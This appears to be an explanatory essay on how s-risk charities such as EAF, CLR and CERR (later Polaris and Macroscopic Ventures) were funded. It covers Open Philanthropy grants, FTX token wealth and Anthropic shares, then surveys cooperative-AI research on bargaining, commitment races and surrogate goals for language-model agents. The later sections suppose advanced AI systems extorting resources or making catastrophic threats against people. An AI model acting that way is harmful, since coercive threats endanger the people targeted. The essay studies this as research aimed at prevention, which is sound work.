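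An EA Forum discussion of the essay, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, was mostly unfavourable. Commenters complained that Knutsson had made little effort to check his claims, had given the people he accused no chance to respond and had published private messages. One thought guidelines against encouraging people to end the world were very reasonable. Knutsson had already corrected an unrelated claim about ghostwriting. The complaints and the correction are good reasons to be cautious about conversations he describes from memory. They matter less for the messages he quotes, and hardly at all for the guidelines, which anyone can now read.

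### EAF's explanation

In December 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote that people worried about extinction and people worried about s-risks had worked together very little before 2018, even though both groups cared about AI. EAF said it had spent four years trying to change this. After feedback from others, it had moved from public moral advocacy towards research on reducing s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. It also felt responsible for ensuring that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writings would share its commitment against violence.

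In the guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues also list the benefits they expected, including better access to large donors, joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, and advice from senior researchers. They thought many of the recommendations would be worth following even if nobody reciprocated.

EAF admitted that it should have consulted people more systematically, and that some in its network were unhappy with the result. It also thought it should have published the full guidelines sooner. But Vollmer described the feedback as largely positive, and said EAF could change or even drop the guidelines after a review.

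### Was the grant conditional?

There is no evidence of a written term that obliged EAF to produce or distribute guidelines, but a looser expectation is much more plausible. Open Philanthropy said that its ambivalence was about communication, and that it wanted the grant to encourage an emphasis on shared objectives. The guidelines addressed that concern, and Beckstead worked on both the guidelines and the grant. EAF also expected the guidelines to make funders more interested. They therefore probably made the grant easier to approve, which fits Knutsson's conversation with the EAF manager. It is not known whether Open Philanthropy would have refused the grant without them.

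Later events suggest that the guidelines were more than EAF's private advice on style. In its report on 2021, CLR wrote that it had extended its "commitment" to them until at least the end of 2022, after talking to Open Philanthropy staff. The two-year grant had ended by then. CLR may have hoped for another, but it also had its own reasons. It said in the same report that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, and that much of its research therefore remained unpublished. CLR had planned to review the guidelines' benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020, but the review was delayed until 2021, and CLR then planned a more thorough one for 2022.

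It's hard to tell how much pessimistic writing the guidelines prevented. Torges tried to change Knutsson's paper and failed. Knutsson also reports that Vollmer spoke to someone who was about to write a forum post quoting the paper, and that Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The post went up in September 2019. But there would be no record of an author who read the guidelines and chose another subject. EAF also recommended private circulation, which makes the effect even harder to measure.

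### Contacts and reputation

EAF's relationship with Beckstead brought it contacts as well as money, and some of the contacts came before the grant. According to Torges's message to Knutsson, Beckstead invited a number of people to the workshop that EAF held near San Francisco in May 2019. EAF had also been able to comment on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. EAF could hardly have bought this access, which mattered because its own publications reached far fewer readers.

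In the second half of 2020 CLR gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and several academic centres for AI safety and research on the far future. The grant was not solely responsible, since EAF had already reported in 2018 that the Global Priorities Institute had cited several of its publications in a research agenda, and that researchers at other organisations usually gave positive feedback in person. The cooperation with Beckstead probably did more than the money to give CLR access to these organisations, though the two were so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate.

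The grant may also have reassured other donors, since a much larger funder had examined EAF and decided to support it. But any donor who read Open Philanthropy's explanation would have learned of its doubts. There is no record of a donor who gave because of the grant.

### Did Open Philanthropy fund the work again?

Open Philanthropy made at least four more grants to EAF, none of them for work on s-risks. The first, of $15,358, paid for research on European development-aid policy. Open Philanthropy then gave $375,000 for research and advocacy in the same field and later added $697,268. A separate grant supported work on European biosecurity policy.

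| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1,000,000 | EAF's research and general operations |
| April 2020 | $15,358 | Development-aid policy |
| October 2020 | $375,000 | Development-aid policy |
| After October 2020 | $697,268 | Development-aid policy |
| Date not established | $200,000 | Biosecurity policy |

These five grants total about $2.29 million, but Open Philanthropy's support for s-risk research was less than half that amount.

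CLR lists Open Philanthropy, under both its old and new names, among its institutional donors, but gives no date or amount. The listing could refer to the 2019 grant, since CLR began as part of EAF. In estimating its assets in December 2021, CLR included about CHF 1.2 million still due from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CHF 270,000 from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), but listed nothing due from Open Philanthropy. The public record contains no direct grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving to CLR after 2019, but the grant database has gaps, so one may exist.

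By 2021, CERR was a more important backer of CLR than Open Philanthropy. CLR reported grants of around $1,240,000 from CERR, more than Open Philanthropy had promised EAF over two years. It warned that it might struggle to keep operating at the same level without CERR's continued support.

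## Where did the wealth of the Center for Emerging Risk Research come from?

Most of the money came from FTT, a digital token that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX created in 2019. Ruairí Donnelly, a co-founder of the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), worked at FTX and converted $562,000 of his salary into FTT at a special price for early employees. FTX sent the tokens to CERR, whose assets reached about $550 million by September 2021. CERR lost more than half of that before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. It had also bought shares in the AI company Anthropic. Those shares may have become worth a fortune too, but the size of the stake is unclear.

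### How CERR began

CERR entered the commercial register in Basel on 18 September 2019, according to the Swiss company directory Moneyhouse. It is legally an association, though people usually call it a foundation. This affects who controls the money, because an association's members can vote to change its statutes, while a Swiss foundation's money is tied to a fixed purpose under state supervision. CERR's members renamed it Polaris Ventures in July 2022, amended the statutes again that September and later widened its purpose. The register lists the board and the people who may sign for the association, but not the members.

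CERR's registered purpose was to improve the quality of life of future generations as much as possible, mainly by supporting research on technological risks and ways to avoid them. The register lists several fields as particularly relevant, including AI, decision theory, game theory, population ethics and research on peace and conflict. These fields overlap heavily with the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) interests in 2018 and 2019. The purpose did not mention suffering, although that was what worried CERR's founders most.

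CERR's 2021 transparency page listed Donnelly as president, David Althaus as vice president, and Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz as the other board members. All four also held roles at EAF. Donnelly's connection to EAF probably goes back to Raising for Effective Giving (REG), the charity for poker players, which EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* entry lists among EAF's projects. In a 2015 online discussion, REG's executive director gave an email address beginning with "ruairi". He gave no surname there, but the first name is unusual outside Ireland, and the register describes Donnelly as an Irish citizen.

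The discussion was about Michael Dickens's *More on REG's Room for More Funding* (2015), in which Dickens asked whether REG could make good use of more donations. A member of REG's staff had told him that about 70% of high-earning poker players already knew of REG, so it was looking for rich people elsewhere, including among fantasy sports players, whose legal position in New York had just become doubtful. The executive director wrote that he was more excited about REG's new work in "trading and finance", where he saw many people with a lot of resources.

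EAF's search for donors in the blockchain community failed. The large cryptocurrency donor was Donnelly, who was already part of EAF's circle before taking a job in the industry.

### The salary and the tokens

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research and later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Donnelly was one of Alameda's first employees and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. He and Bankman-Fried shared an interest in effective altruism and AI.

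FTX issued a token called FTT for use on its exchange. Customers who held FTT paid lower trading fees, and FTX used part of its revenue to buy tokens back. People therefore had reason to pay more for FTT when they expected the exchange to do well, even though it was not a share in the company.

In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported how CERR had acquired its tokens. *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary of that report from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), says that FTX offered early employees FTT for 5 cents each. Trading opened to the public at $1 some weeks later. Donnelly accepted the offer and asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of his salary:

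$562,000 ÷ $0.05 = 11,240,000 tokens

11,240,000 × $1 = $11,240,000

At the opening price, the tokens were therefore worth 20 times the salary he had given up. Donnelly's lawyer provided the salary figure and the number of tokens, which ABI rounds to 11.2 million. CERR's financial statements record the transfer to the charity. According to those statements and people familiar with the matter, CERR also made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly was still at FTX.

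It's hard to say how much Donnelly gave. He gave up $562,000 in pay, but he could have kept the tokens and sold them for perhaps $11 million soon after trading opened, and he might have made far more by holding them longer. The exact date of the transfer would help, because tokens that CERR received before public trading had no market price yet, but ABI's summary doesn't give it.

ABI's version of the article's headline refers to "insider" token prices. The law firm Mintz, where Donnelly's lawyer worked, gives the headline as *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, so the newspaper may have changed the word. "Employee" describes the offer better, since Donnelly wasn't the only person to receive it. The later sales raise the separate question of whether he misused inside knowledge, because a chief of staff can be expected to know more about an exchange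 than the people who buy its token. ABI does not report that he did, and Mintz says that nobody had accused him of misconduct.

### Could the tokens explain the whole fortune?

Some retellings of the article give figures that don't add up. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* says that the charity sold its tokens for $1 each in 2019 and 2020, for a total of $150 million. At that price, 11.24 million tokens would bring in only $11.24 million. The same piece later describes the $150 million as the charity's total assets, which is much more plausible.

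The table lists estimates of CERR's assets on several dates. Editors of the EA Forum wiki recorded the figures for 2020 to 2022. They took the first from a document by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and cited CERR's transparency page as a source in 2021. The last column shows the price per token that would account for each estimate if CERR had kept all 11.24 million tokens and owned nothing else.

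| Date | Reported assets | Value needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | $4 |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million, mostly illiquid | $31 |
| September 2021 | $550 million, mostly illiquid | $49 |
| July 2022 | $200 million | $18 |
| February 2023 | $150 million, including money frozen at FTX | $13 |

CERR did not keep all its tokens, so the ones it kept must have risen further, or it must have made money elsewhere. If it had sold half of them for $1 each by the end of 2020, it would have received $5.6 million, and the rest would have had to be worth about $97 each in September 2021 to bring the total to $550 million. The more tokens CERR sold early, the less plausible it is that FTT alone made it so rich.

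The Journal's sources also attributed only part of the charity's wealth to FTT. CryptoPotato reports them as saying that a majority came from Donnelly's transfer, which could mean 51% or 95%. The rest may have come from other cryptocurrencies, shares or donors.

The two largest figures are for assets that were "mostly illiquid", meaning that most of them couldn't be sold quickly at the stated price. For example, the owner of a large block of a thinly traded token may see a price of $40, but trying to sell the whole block in a week would push that price down. CERR therefore could not have paid out anything like $550 million in September 2021.

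CERR made its $15 million commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation in the middle of this rise. That sum was a third of CERR's assets in late 2020, but only about 4% at the end of May.

CERR's assets then fell by about $350 million, or 64%, between September 2021 and July 2022. Cryptocurrency prices dropped steeply during those months. Grants and investments will have used some of the money too, though buying shares doesn't in itself reduce a charity's assets. FTX was still in business in July 2022, so its bankruptcy can't explain this loss. After July 2022, the total fell by about another $50 million.

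### The frozen account

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, it froze its customers' accounts. The charity, by then called Polaris Ventures, had about $30 million on the exchange, a fifth of its remaining assets. It had grown rich from FTX's token, so keeping money on the exchange exposed it to the company's failure in a second way.

Polaris tried to sell its rights to the account for a fraction of their face value, according to CryptoSlate. Creditors often do this to get out of a long bankruptcy. If an investor had offered 20 cents on the dollar, for example, Polaris would have received $6 million immediately, and the investor would have collected whatever FTX's estate eventually paid on the $30 million. CryptoSlate also reports that Polaris had filed a motion to unlock the money, which ABI's summary does not mention. The articles appeared while Polaris was still looking for a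 buyer, so they don't show whether it found one or how much of the $30 million it recovered.

The estate, which collects FTX's assets to repay FTX's creditors, could also have tried to take money from Polaris. In December 2022 it said it would arrange for charities and political campaigns to return money from FTX, and would sue for it, with interest, if they refused. This warning was general, and ABI and CryptoSlate report no demand addressed to Polaris.

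Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, answered that the tokens had replaced his client's unpaid wages and "were not FTX’s funds". CryptoSlate attributes this to a court filing of 14 February 2023, but Halperin's own firm says he said it to the Wall Street Journal. A lawyer's statement to a newspaper has no legal force, and Halperin was being paid to defend Donnelly, but his distinction matters because an American bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover what a company gave away before it failed, for instance if the company received too little in return. FTX would have received nothing for a gift to the charity, whereas paying Donnelly's wages to a recipient he had chosen would have settled a debt.

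ABI's account offers arguments for both the estate and Donnelly. The charity's financial statements apparently describe the tokens as a grant from FTX, which sounds like a gift by the company. But FTX sent them at Donnelly's request after he had given up his pay. The estate might also have objected to the price, since FTX settled a debt of $562,000 with tokens that sold for 20 times as much a few weeks later. Donnelly could reply that FTT had no public price when he accepted the offer, and that other early employees could buy on the same terms. The timing probably helped him too. The transfer seems to date from 2019, about three years before the bankruptcy, and the federal rule on such transfers normally covers only the two years before a bankruptcy. Some state laws cover a longer period.

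Two other charities were involved in disputes or settlements with the estate that offer a comparison with Polaris. Effective Ventures UK, a British charity that housed several effective altruist projects, confirmed that it had paid the estate $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024). This was all it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee whom Bankman-Fried had recruited, wanted $650,000 of his bonus pay to go to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism. A Delaware bankruptcy court allowed this in January 2026, and the trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors appealed within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

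| Charity | What it received or was due to receive | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris Ventures | FTT in place of $562,000 of an employee's salary | Donnelly's lawyer denied that FTX owned the tokens |
| Effective Ventures UK | $4.3 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022 | Repaid the full amount |
| 1Day Sooner | $650,000 of an employee's bonus | Court sided with the employee; the trust appealed |

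The tokens are more like the bonus than like the grants to Effective Ventures UK, because Donnelly and Rheingans-Yoo each gave away their own pay, while FTX and its foundation chose to make the grants, in the same year that FTX collapsed. The Delaware decision therefore somewhat supports Halperin's argument that an employee's donated pay is different from a gift by the company.

The support is limited, even apart from the appeal. Rheingans-Yoo was a creditor who wanted the estate to pay a bonus, whereas Polaris had received its tokens years earlier and had sold many of them. Allowing a claim for unpaid wages doesn't settle whether an estate can recover an old payment. The bonus also didn't raise the question of who should benefit when $562,000 of pay turns into tokens worth $11 million.

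### The shares in Anthropic

Donnelly left FTX and Alameda to concentrate on the charity, which began to invest in AI companies. CERR took part in two early funding rounds of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry, the first round, a Series A in 2021, raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led that round. Bankman-Fried led the Series B, which raised $580 million in 2022, about half a year before FTX failed. Other people from FTX and Alameda also invested in that round.

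The EA Forum entry gives totals for the rounds but not how much each investor contributed, so CERR could have put in anything from a nominal sum to tens of millions of dollars. Its reported assets don't narrow this down much, because they combine shares, tokens and all its other assets into one figure.

To value the stake today, one would need to know the share of Anthropic that CERR bought, how far later share issues had reduced it, whether CERR had sold any of it, and what the whole company was worth:

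value of stake = share bought × fraction left after dilution and sales × value of company

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose a charity pays $5 million for 1% of a young company, and later share issues dilute its stake to 0.5%. If the company is then worth $100 billion, the stake is worth $500 million, 100 times what the charity paid. If the charity had bought only a tenth as many shares, its stake would be worth $50 million. The $500 million would roughly match CERR's peak reported assets, while the $50 million would fund less than two years of grants at its successor's 2025 level.

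Anthropic had become a public company by November 2026, so its shares now have a market price, though early investors often have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. It is unclear whether CERR's successor, Macroscopic Ventures, still owns any shares. The EA Forum describes Macroscopic's Series A and Series B purchases as "past investments", which could mean that it has sold the shares or only that it bought them some time ago.

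Such an investment also gives a charity a financial interest in the industry whose risks it wants to reduce. If Macroscopic still holds the shares, Anthropic's commercial success increases the money available for grants on AI safety. That may be a sensible hedge, since Macroscopic would have the most to spend when AI companies were growing fastest. But it could also make the charity less willing to support anyone who wants to restrain Anthropic.

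### What Macroscopic spends now

Macroscopic gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum entry, last edited in April 2026. The grants directory Granted AI puts the 2024 figure at about $10 million. If both are right, Macroscopic's giving roughly tripled in a year, but the directory gives no source for its figure and misstates another. It says Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in total grants, while Macroscopic's own profile on Idealist, a non-profit jobs site, says it puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments combined.

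Macroscopic's version is the better guide, though "up to" means the sum is a maximum rather than a planned amount. It includes share purchases, so a large part of the money could go to an AI start-up. The 2025 grants came to less than a third of the maximum, and it isn't clear how much Macroscopic invested that year.

These sums suggest that the charity has become richer since the collapse of FTX. The $150 million it had in February 2023 would have let it give away $30 million a year for five years, or deploy $100 million a year for eighteen months. Macroscopic says its team of 14 is growing fast and expects to deploy "significantly more capital" in the years ahead, so it seems unlikely that it is planning to use up its capital. A rise in the value of its Anthropic shares is an obvious possible explanation for the increase in its wealth, but new donors or other investments could also account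 for it.

Macroscopic's work on AI covers governance and policy, cooperative AI, and the welfare of AI systems, including whether such systems could suffer and how people should treat them if so. It also wants to stop malevolent or fanatical people from using AI to cause a catastrophe. It considers two fields relevant to this goal: information security and compute governance, which deals with who may use the chips that advanced AI needs. Even if a model's developers used every safety technique available, a violent group could steal the model and do great harm with it.

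In April 2020, well before Macroscopic took its present name, Althaus and Tobias Baumann published a long post on reducing the long-term risks from malevolent people. At least one of Macroscopic's causes therefore goes back to a board member's own research.

The association added animal welfare to its stated aims more recently. Its 2023 register entry doesn't mention animals, but by June 2026 its stated purpose also allowed it to work on protecting animals and reducing their suffering, according to Online Info, another Swiss company directory. Macroscopic's Idealist profile lists animal welfare alongside AI and the risks from malevolent people. The addition was partly a return to the founders' old interests, since EAF had once housed projects on farmed and wild animals.

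Besides CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic has funded the Institute for Law and AI and a New York University programme on the minds and moral status of animals and AI. Granted AI also lists as grantees Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

### Who decides

The four people on CERR's board in 2021 were also on Macroscopic's in June 2026: Donnelly as president, Althaus as vice president, and Vollmer and Kestenholz. Vollmer is also registered as a member of the management. Online Info lists 12 registered persons, but only six different people, because it repeats old entries when someone has moved house or gained new powers. The other two are Adrian Hutter and Stefan Huber, who may sign for the association but aren't on the board. A Stefan Huber also helped found REG, but it's not established whether he is the same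 man.

Most of the six can sign only with a second person, so Donnelly cannot commit the association's money alone, even though most of it came from his salary. Kestenholz can sign alone, according to his newest entry. These rules determine who can conclude a contract, and we can learn little from them about how Macroscopic picks its grantees. The board might vote on every grant, or it might leave the smaller ones to the staff.

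The founders have sometimes been on both sides of a grant, since CERR gave money to CLR, where Vollmer was a trustee, and to EAF, which Donnelly chaired. Charities commonly handle such conflicts by asking the person concerned to leave the room for the decision. The register can't show whether CERR did so. Even if it did, the remaining board members would have been judging the plans of people they knew, since they had all worked in the same small circle.

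## Why would a funder worried about suffering pay for cooperative AI?

People around the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) thought that some of the worst possible futures could start with a threat or a war between powerful AI systems. If they were right, research that helps such systems reach agreements is a way to prevent suffering. CERR itself said less in public, and neither its registered purpose nor its statement on an early website of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) mentions suffering.

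*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), sets out the argument. Jesse Clifton was a doctoral student in statistics who had joined the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) part-time in 2019. He thanks David Althaus and Jonas Vollmer for comments on drafts, so at least two of CERR's founders knew this reasoning before they committed the $15 million.

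### The argument and its evidence

The case for funding cooperative AI has five premises:

- Powerful AI systems may act for rival parties.
- Bargaining between them can fail.
- The resulting threats and conflicts could cause suffering on a vast scale.
- Research on commitment and bargaining makes this less likely.
- Few others pay for that research.

Clifton writes about "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If one actor controlled all of it, that actor would have no equal to bargain with. Clifton accepts that this looks safer at first, but doubts that it is that simple, because scholars of international relations have long argued about which distribution of power is safest. Rivalry between AI systems is plausible. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind, among others, offered research money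 to study large populations of AI agents "deployed by multiple actors". Nobody knows whether several rivals will still be of similar strength when AI becomes transformative. If they are, making each system obey its owner wouldn't remove the problem, because the owners could still come into conflict, as countries with obedient armies do.

The evidence that bargaining can fail is much better, though it comes from people and states. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, a war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and both agree that the first country has a 60% chance of winning. On average, fighting gives the first country 60 − 20 = 40 and the second 40 − 20 = 20. If they let a trusted computer simulation of the war decide who gets the territory, they can expect 60 and 40. Clifton takes this idea from the political scientist Robert Powell, who used it to show that rational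 countries needn't fight merely because they can't divide a territory.

The two countries may still fight if they disagree about the odds. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each, each expects 80 − 20 = 60 from war. No settlement of a territory worth 100 can give both of them 60. If the damage to each were 40 instead, each would expect only 40 from war, and an even chance of getting the territory would satisfy both.

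Countries may also be unable to trust each other's promises. A country that expects to become weaker may attack while it is still strong, because its rival can't credibly promise to be generous later. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's online version of the agenda, this can happen even if both sides know everything relevant and can divide the stakes. Clifton cites an experiment in which people playing a war game went to war much more often when they couldn't make enforceable commitments.

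But the ability to make commitments can also be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first, and they crash if both do it at once. AI systems that can bind themselves quickly might get into a "commitment race" like this. Clifton credits the term to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the EAF Fund's first grantees.

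There is far less evidence that such failures would cause suffering on a vast scale. The argument is that whoever makes a threat will choose something the target badly wants to avoid, which may be the suffering of others if the target cares about them. In the preface to the agenda, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that threats against "altruistic values" may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cited the Cold War as an example of dangerous threats, but the superpowers never carried out their nuclear threats, which is also evidence that deterrence can hold. The agenda gives no probability for such a catastrophe. Readers who doubt that future AI systems could create suffering with few resources, or would ever try to, will find this the weakest step in the argument.

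Part of the evidence that research can help is mathematical. In the fishing example from the first section, both companies earned 1 because neither agent could trust the other to hold back. Suppose each company instead submits a program that can read its rival's code. The program holds back if that code is identical to its own and otherwise fishes as hard as it can. If both companies submit this program, both earn 3, and a company that submits anything else earns at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published this solution in 2004. It is fragile, because a difference of one character in the code ends the cooperation. A company would also still have to prove that its boats will do what the program tells them.

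The claim that few others paid for this work was reasonable in 2020. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) examined which kinds of games researchers cited. In machine learning, around 10–15% of citations to research on several interacting agents went to work on games of pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, compared with 2% in economics. Yet these games are rare among possible games, and they leave no room for cooperation.

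Cooperative AI research has more backers now. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names a philanthropic organisation, an AI company and a British government research agency as partners. A funder can no longer assume that research on AI agents in general would go unfunded, but some of the topics closest to s-risks still get little attention.

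### A threat in numbers

One of those topics is surrogate goals, which are harmless substitute targets for threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a dispute between two businesses. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market.

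Clifton's agenda has payoffs for a game of this kind in abstract points. At $50 a point, they fit the story of the adverts:

| What happens | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| Alice makes a threat and Bob's agent gives in | −$250 | +$250 |
| Bob's agent refuses and Alice runs the adverts | −$500 | −$100 |
| With a surrogate goal: Bob's agent refuses and Alice burns $95 | $0 | −$95 |

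If Alice runs the adverts, she and Bob are both worse off than if she had never made the threat or if Bob's agent had given in. Once the agent has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending the $100. If she were purely rational and never expected to meet Bob again, she would therefore back down, and an agent that knew this would always refuse. But Alice may have paid an agency in advance to run the adverts automatically unless Bob leaves, or she may want a reputation for keeping her word. If she then misjudges how Bob's agent will respond, she ends up carrying out a threat that neither of them wanted carried out.

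Suppose the agent gives in 80% of the time. On average, a threat then brings Alice and Bob:

Alice: 0.8 × $250 − 0.2 × $100 = $180

Bob: −0.8 × $250 − 0.2 × $500 = −$300

Now Bob instructs his agent to treat the burning of $95 exactly as it would treat $100 worth of hostile adverts. Alice can threaten to burn money instead, which is slightly cheaper for her and just as likely to work:

Alice: 0.8 × $250 − 0.2 × $95 = $181

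Bob: −0.8 × $250 − 0.2 × $0 = −$200

Bob's expected loss falls by a third, and Alice is a dollar better off, so she has no reason to resist the change. The change also barely increases her incentive to make threats. With the adverts, she expects to profit from a threat if she thinks the agent will give in more than 29% of the time, compared with 28% with the burnt money.

The surrogate goal does not reduce the $200 that Bob can expect to lose to extortion. A donor who worries mainly about suffering may accept that loss. If Alice were a powerful AI system that threatened to torture people, a surrogate goal would prevent the torture whenever she carried out her threat, though she could still extort resources and might use them to do harm.

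### Getting an agent to care about burnt money

The scheme works only if Bob's agent gives in as often as before. If the agent reasons that burnt money hurts nobody, it will refuse, and Alice will go back to threatening to run adverts. Alice must also believe that the agent has changed.

Tobias Baumann, who credits Caspar Oesterheld with first suggesting the idea to him, described these conditions in 2017. His *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the goal wouldn't disturb the agent's ordinary work. But someone might threaten both to create the sphere and to kill the agent, to make the threat bigger. An agent that truly dreads the sphere might also adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, and so on without end.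 Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that both sides may be unsure how attractive one threat is relative to the other. Bob would then struggle to choose a substitute that costs Alice about the same as the adverts.

Oesterheld and his co-authors ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether language models gave in to both equally often. They tried several methods:

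- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Another was to train a model to answer threats to burn money as it had previously answered ordinary threats.
- A third method split the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether a text contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten text without seeing the original. In a variant, the researchers trained a model specially for the rewriting.

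Training made the two kinds of response match most closely. The three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. In these, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with roughly 9% for the trained models. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method overall.

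These results show that a language model can imitate a surrogate goal in simple cases, but the experiments included no opponent making threats, so they don't show that one would switch to the harmless target. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile adverts with adverts of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were well behind the best systems of 2026. Better models may do the task more easily, but they may also detect more quickly that the burnt money doesn't matter.

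### Two agendas for research on cooperation

CLR's agenda came out in January 2020, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* followed in December. Six of the later paper's eight authors worked only at DeepMind, and a seventh split her time between DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. The lead author, Allan Dafoe, was at Oxford. GovAI, his research centre, says in its summary of the paper that it inspired CAIF's work.

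Both agendas deal with situations in which interests partly conflict, and both identify hidden information and the inability to make credible promises as major causes of failed cooperation. They draw on the same research about why states go to war. They also call for research on cooperation among AI systems that learn by trial and error, and warn that the research could make coercion easier. This overlap doesn't show that money from CERR influenced the later paper, whose first draft dates from August 2019.

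| | CLR's agenda | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between transformative AI systems | Help people and machines improve their joint welfare |
| Typical examples | War, extortion, doomsday devices | Self-driving cars, trade, pandemic preparedness |
| Topics with a section only here | Surrogate goals, decisions by agents that cannot communicate, the balance of power between AI developers | Teaching, building a shared language, voting and reputation systems |
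| AI systems with the wrong goals | Asks how they might behave and whether other systems could cooperate with them | Mostly leaves the problem to other fields and takes agents' goals as given |

The difference in purpose affects which problems seem important. For Dafoe and colleagues, a typical commitment problem arises when a car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver will make room only if the car commits to moving on rather than staying in her lane. If they fail to agree, somebody loses a little time. Clifton's typical commitment problem is an AI system that has bound itself to carry out a terrible threat. The mathematics may be similar, but a traffic planner would be satisfied with a small improvement in the average outcome, while someone worried about s-risks cares mostly about the rare disaster.

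The least conventional part of CLR's agenda is about agents that can't influence each other but still treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Clifton's example has 20 people who can't communicate. Each can either take $5 or give $2 to each of the others. Each gets $5 if everyone takes the money and $38 if everyone gives. A participant who believes that the others think exactly as she does may decide to give, since her choice suggests that they will give too. Clifton wants to know whether advanced AI systems would reason this way about distant agents they can never contact. A reader who finds this far-fetched can still accept the argument about threats, which doesn't depend on it.

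### Could cooperation research make things worse?

Cooperation benefits those who cooperate, but not necessarily anyone else. Companies could use AI to keep prices high without discussing them, and criminals benefit from better ways to trust each other. Many of the skills used in cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands its rival's fears can offer a better deal or make a more frightening threat. Clifton also raised this possibility, and noted that some critics blame the naive use of game theory for harm during the Cold War.

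In reply, Dafoe's team hypothesizes that large increases in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm if many parties share them. The team argues that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched. It also argues that nuclear weapons haven't made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them treat each other more carefully.

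This reply should be less reassuring to a donor worried about s-risks than to someone working on everyday coordination problems such as traffic, because two equally matched powers may deter each other for decades and still do unprecedented harm if deterrence fails once. Dafoe's team itself says that the argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything.

A more convincing reply is to choose projects carefully, which CAIF says it does by favouring skills that are hard to misuse. For example, contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than devices that let one party commit on its own. Surrogate goals also do well by this standard, because they are meant to make carried-out threats less harmful without making threats more attractive. CAIF has also paid for research on the danger itself. *Recent Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* describes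 a project by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure coercive abilities in AI systems. But funders have to judge in advance how people will use a result, and they will sometimes be wrong.

### Does general research reach the worst cases?

A donor could fund years of work on shared fisheries and lane changes without making a catastrophic threat any less likely. CAIF has also invited proposals for AI tools that help people cooperate, but tools for human negotiators may not affect conflicts between AI systems.

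One reply is that work on the worst cases needs a wider field to draw on. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that advanced AI agents differ from the players game theorists usually study, so the theory needs extending. A researcher who learns how AI agents make commitments in ordinary settings can later apply that knowledge to threats. People from the s-risk circle have also taken part in the wider field. Clifton and Oesterheld, for example, co-wrote a CAIF report on conflict, collusion and other dangers, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), with many others, including researchers from DeepMind and several universities.

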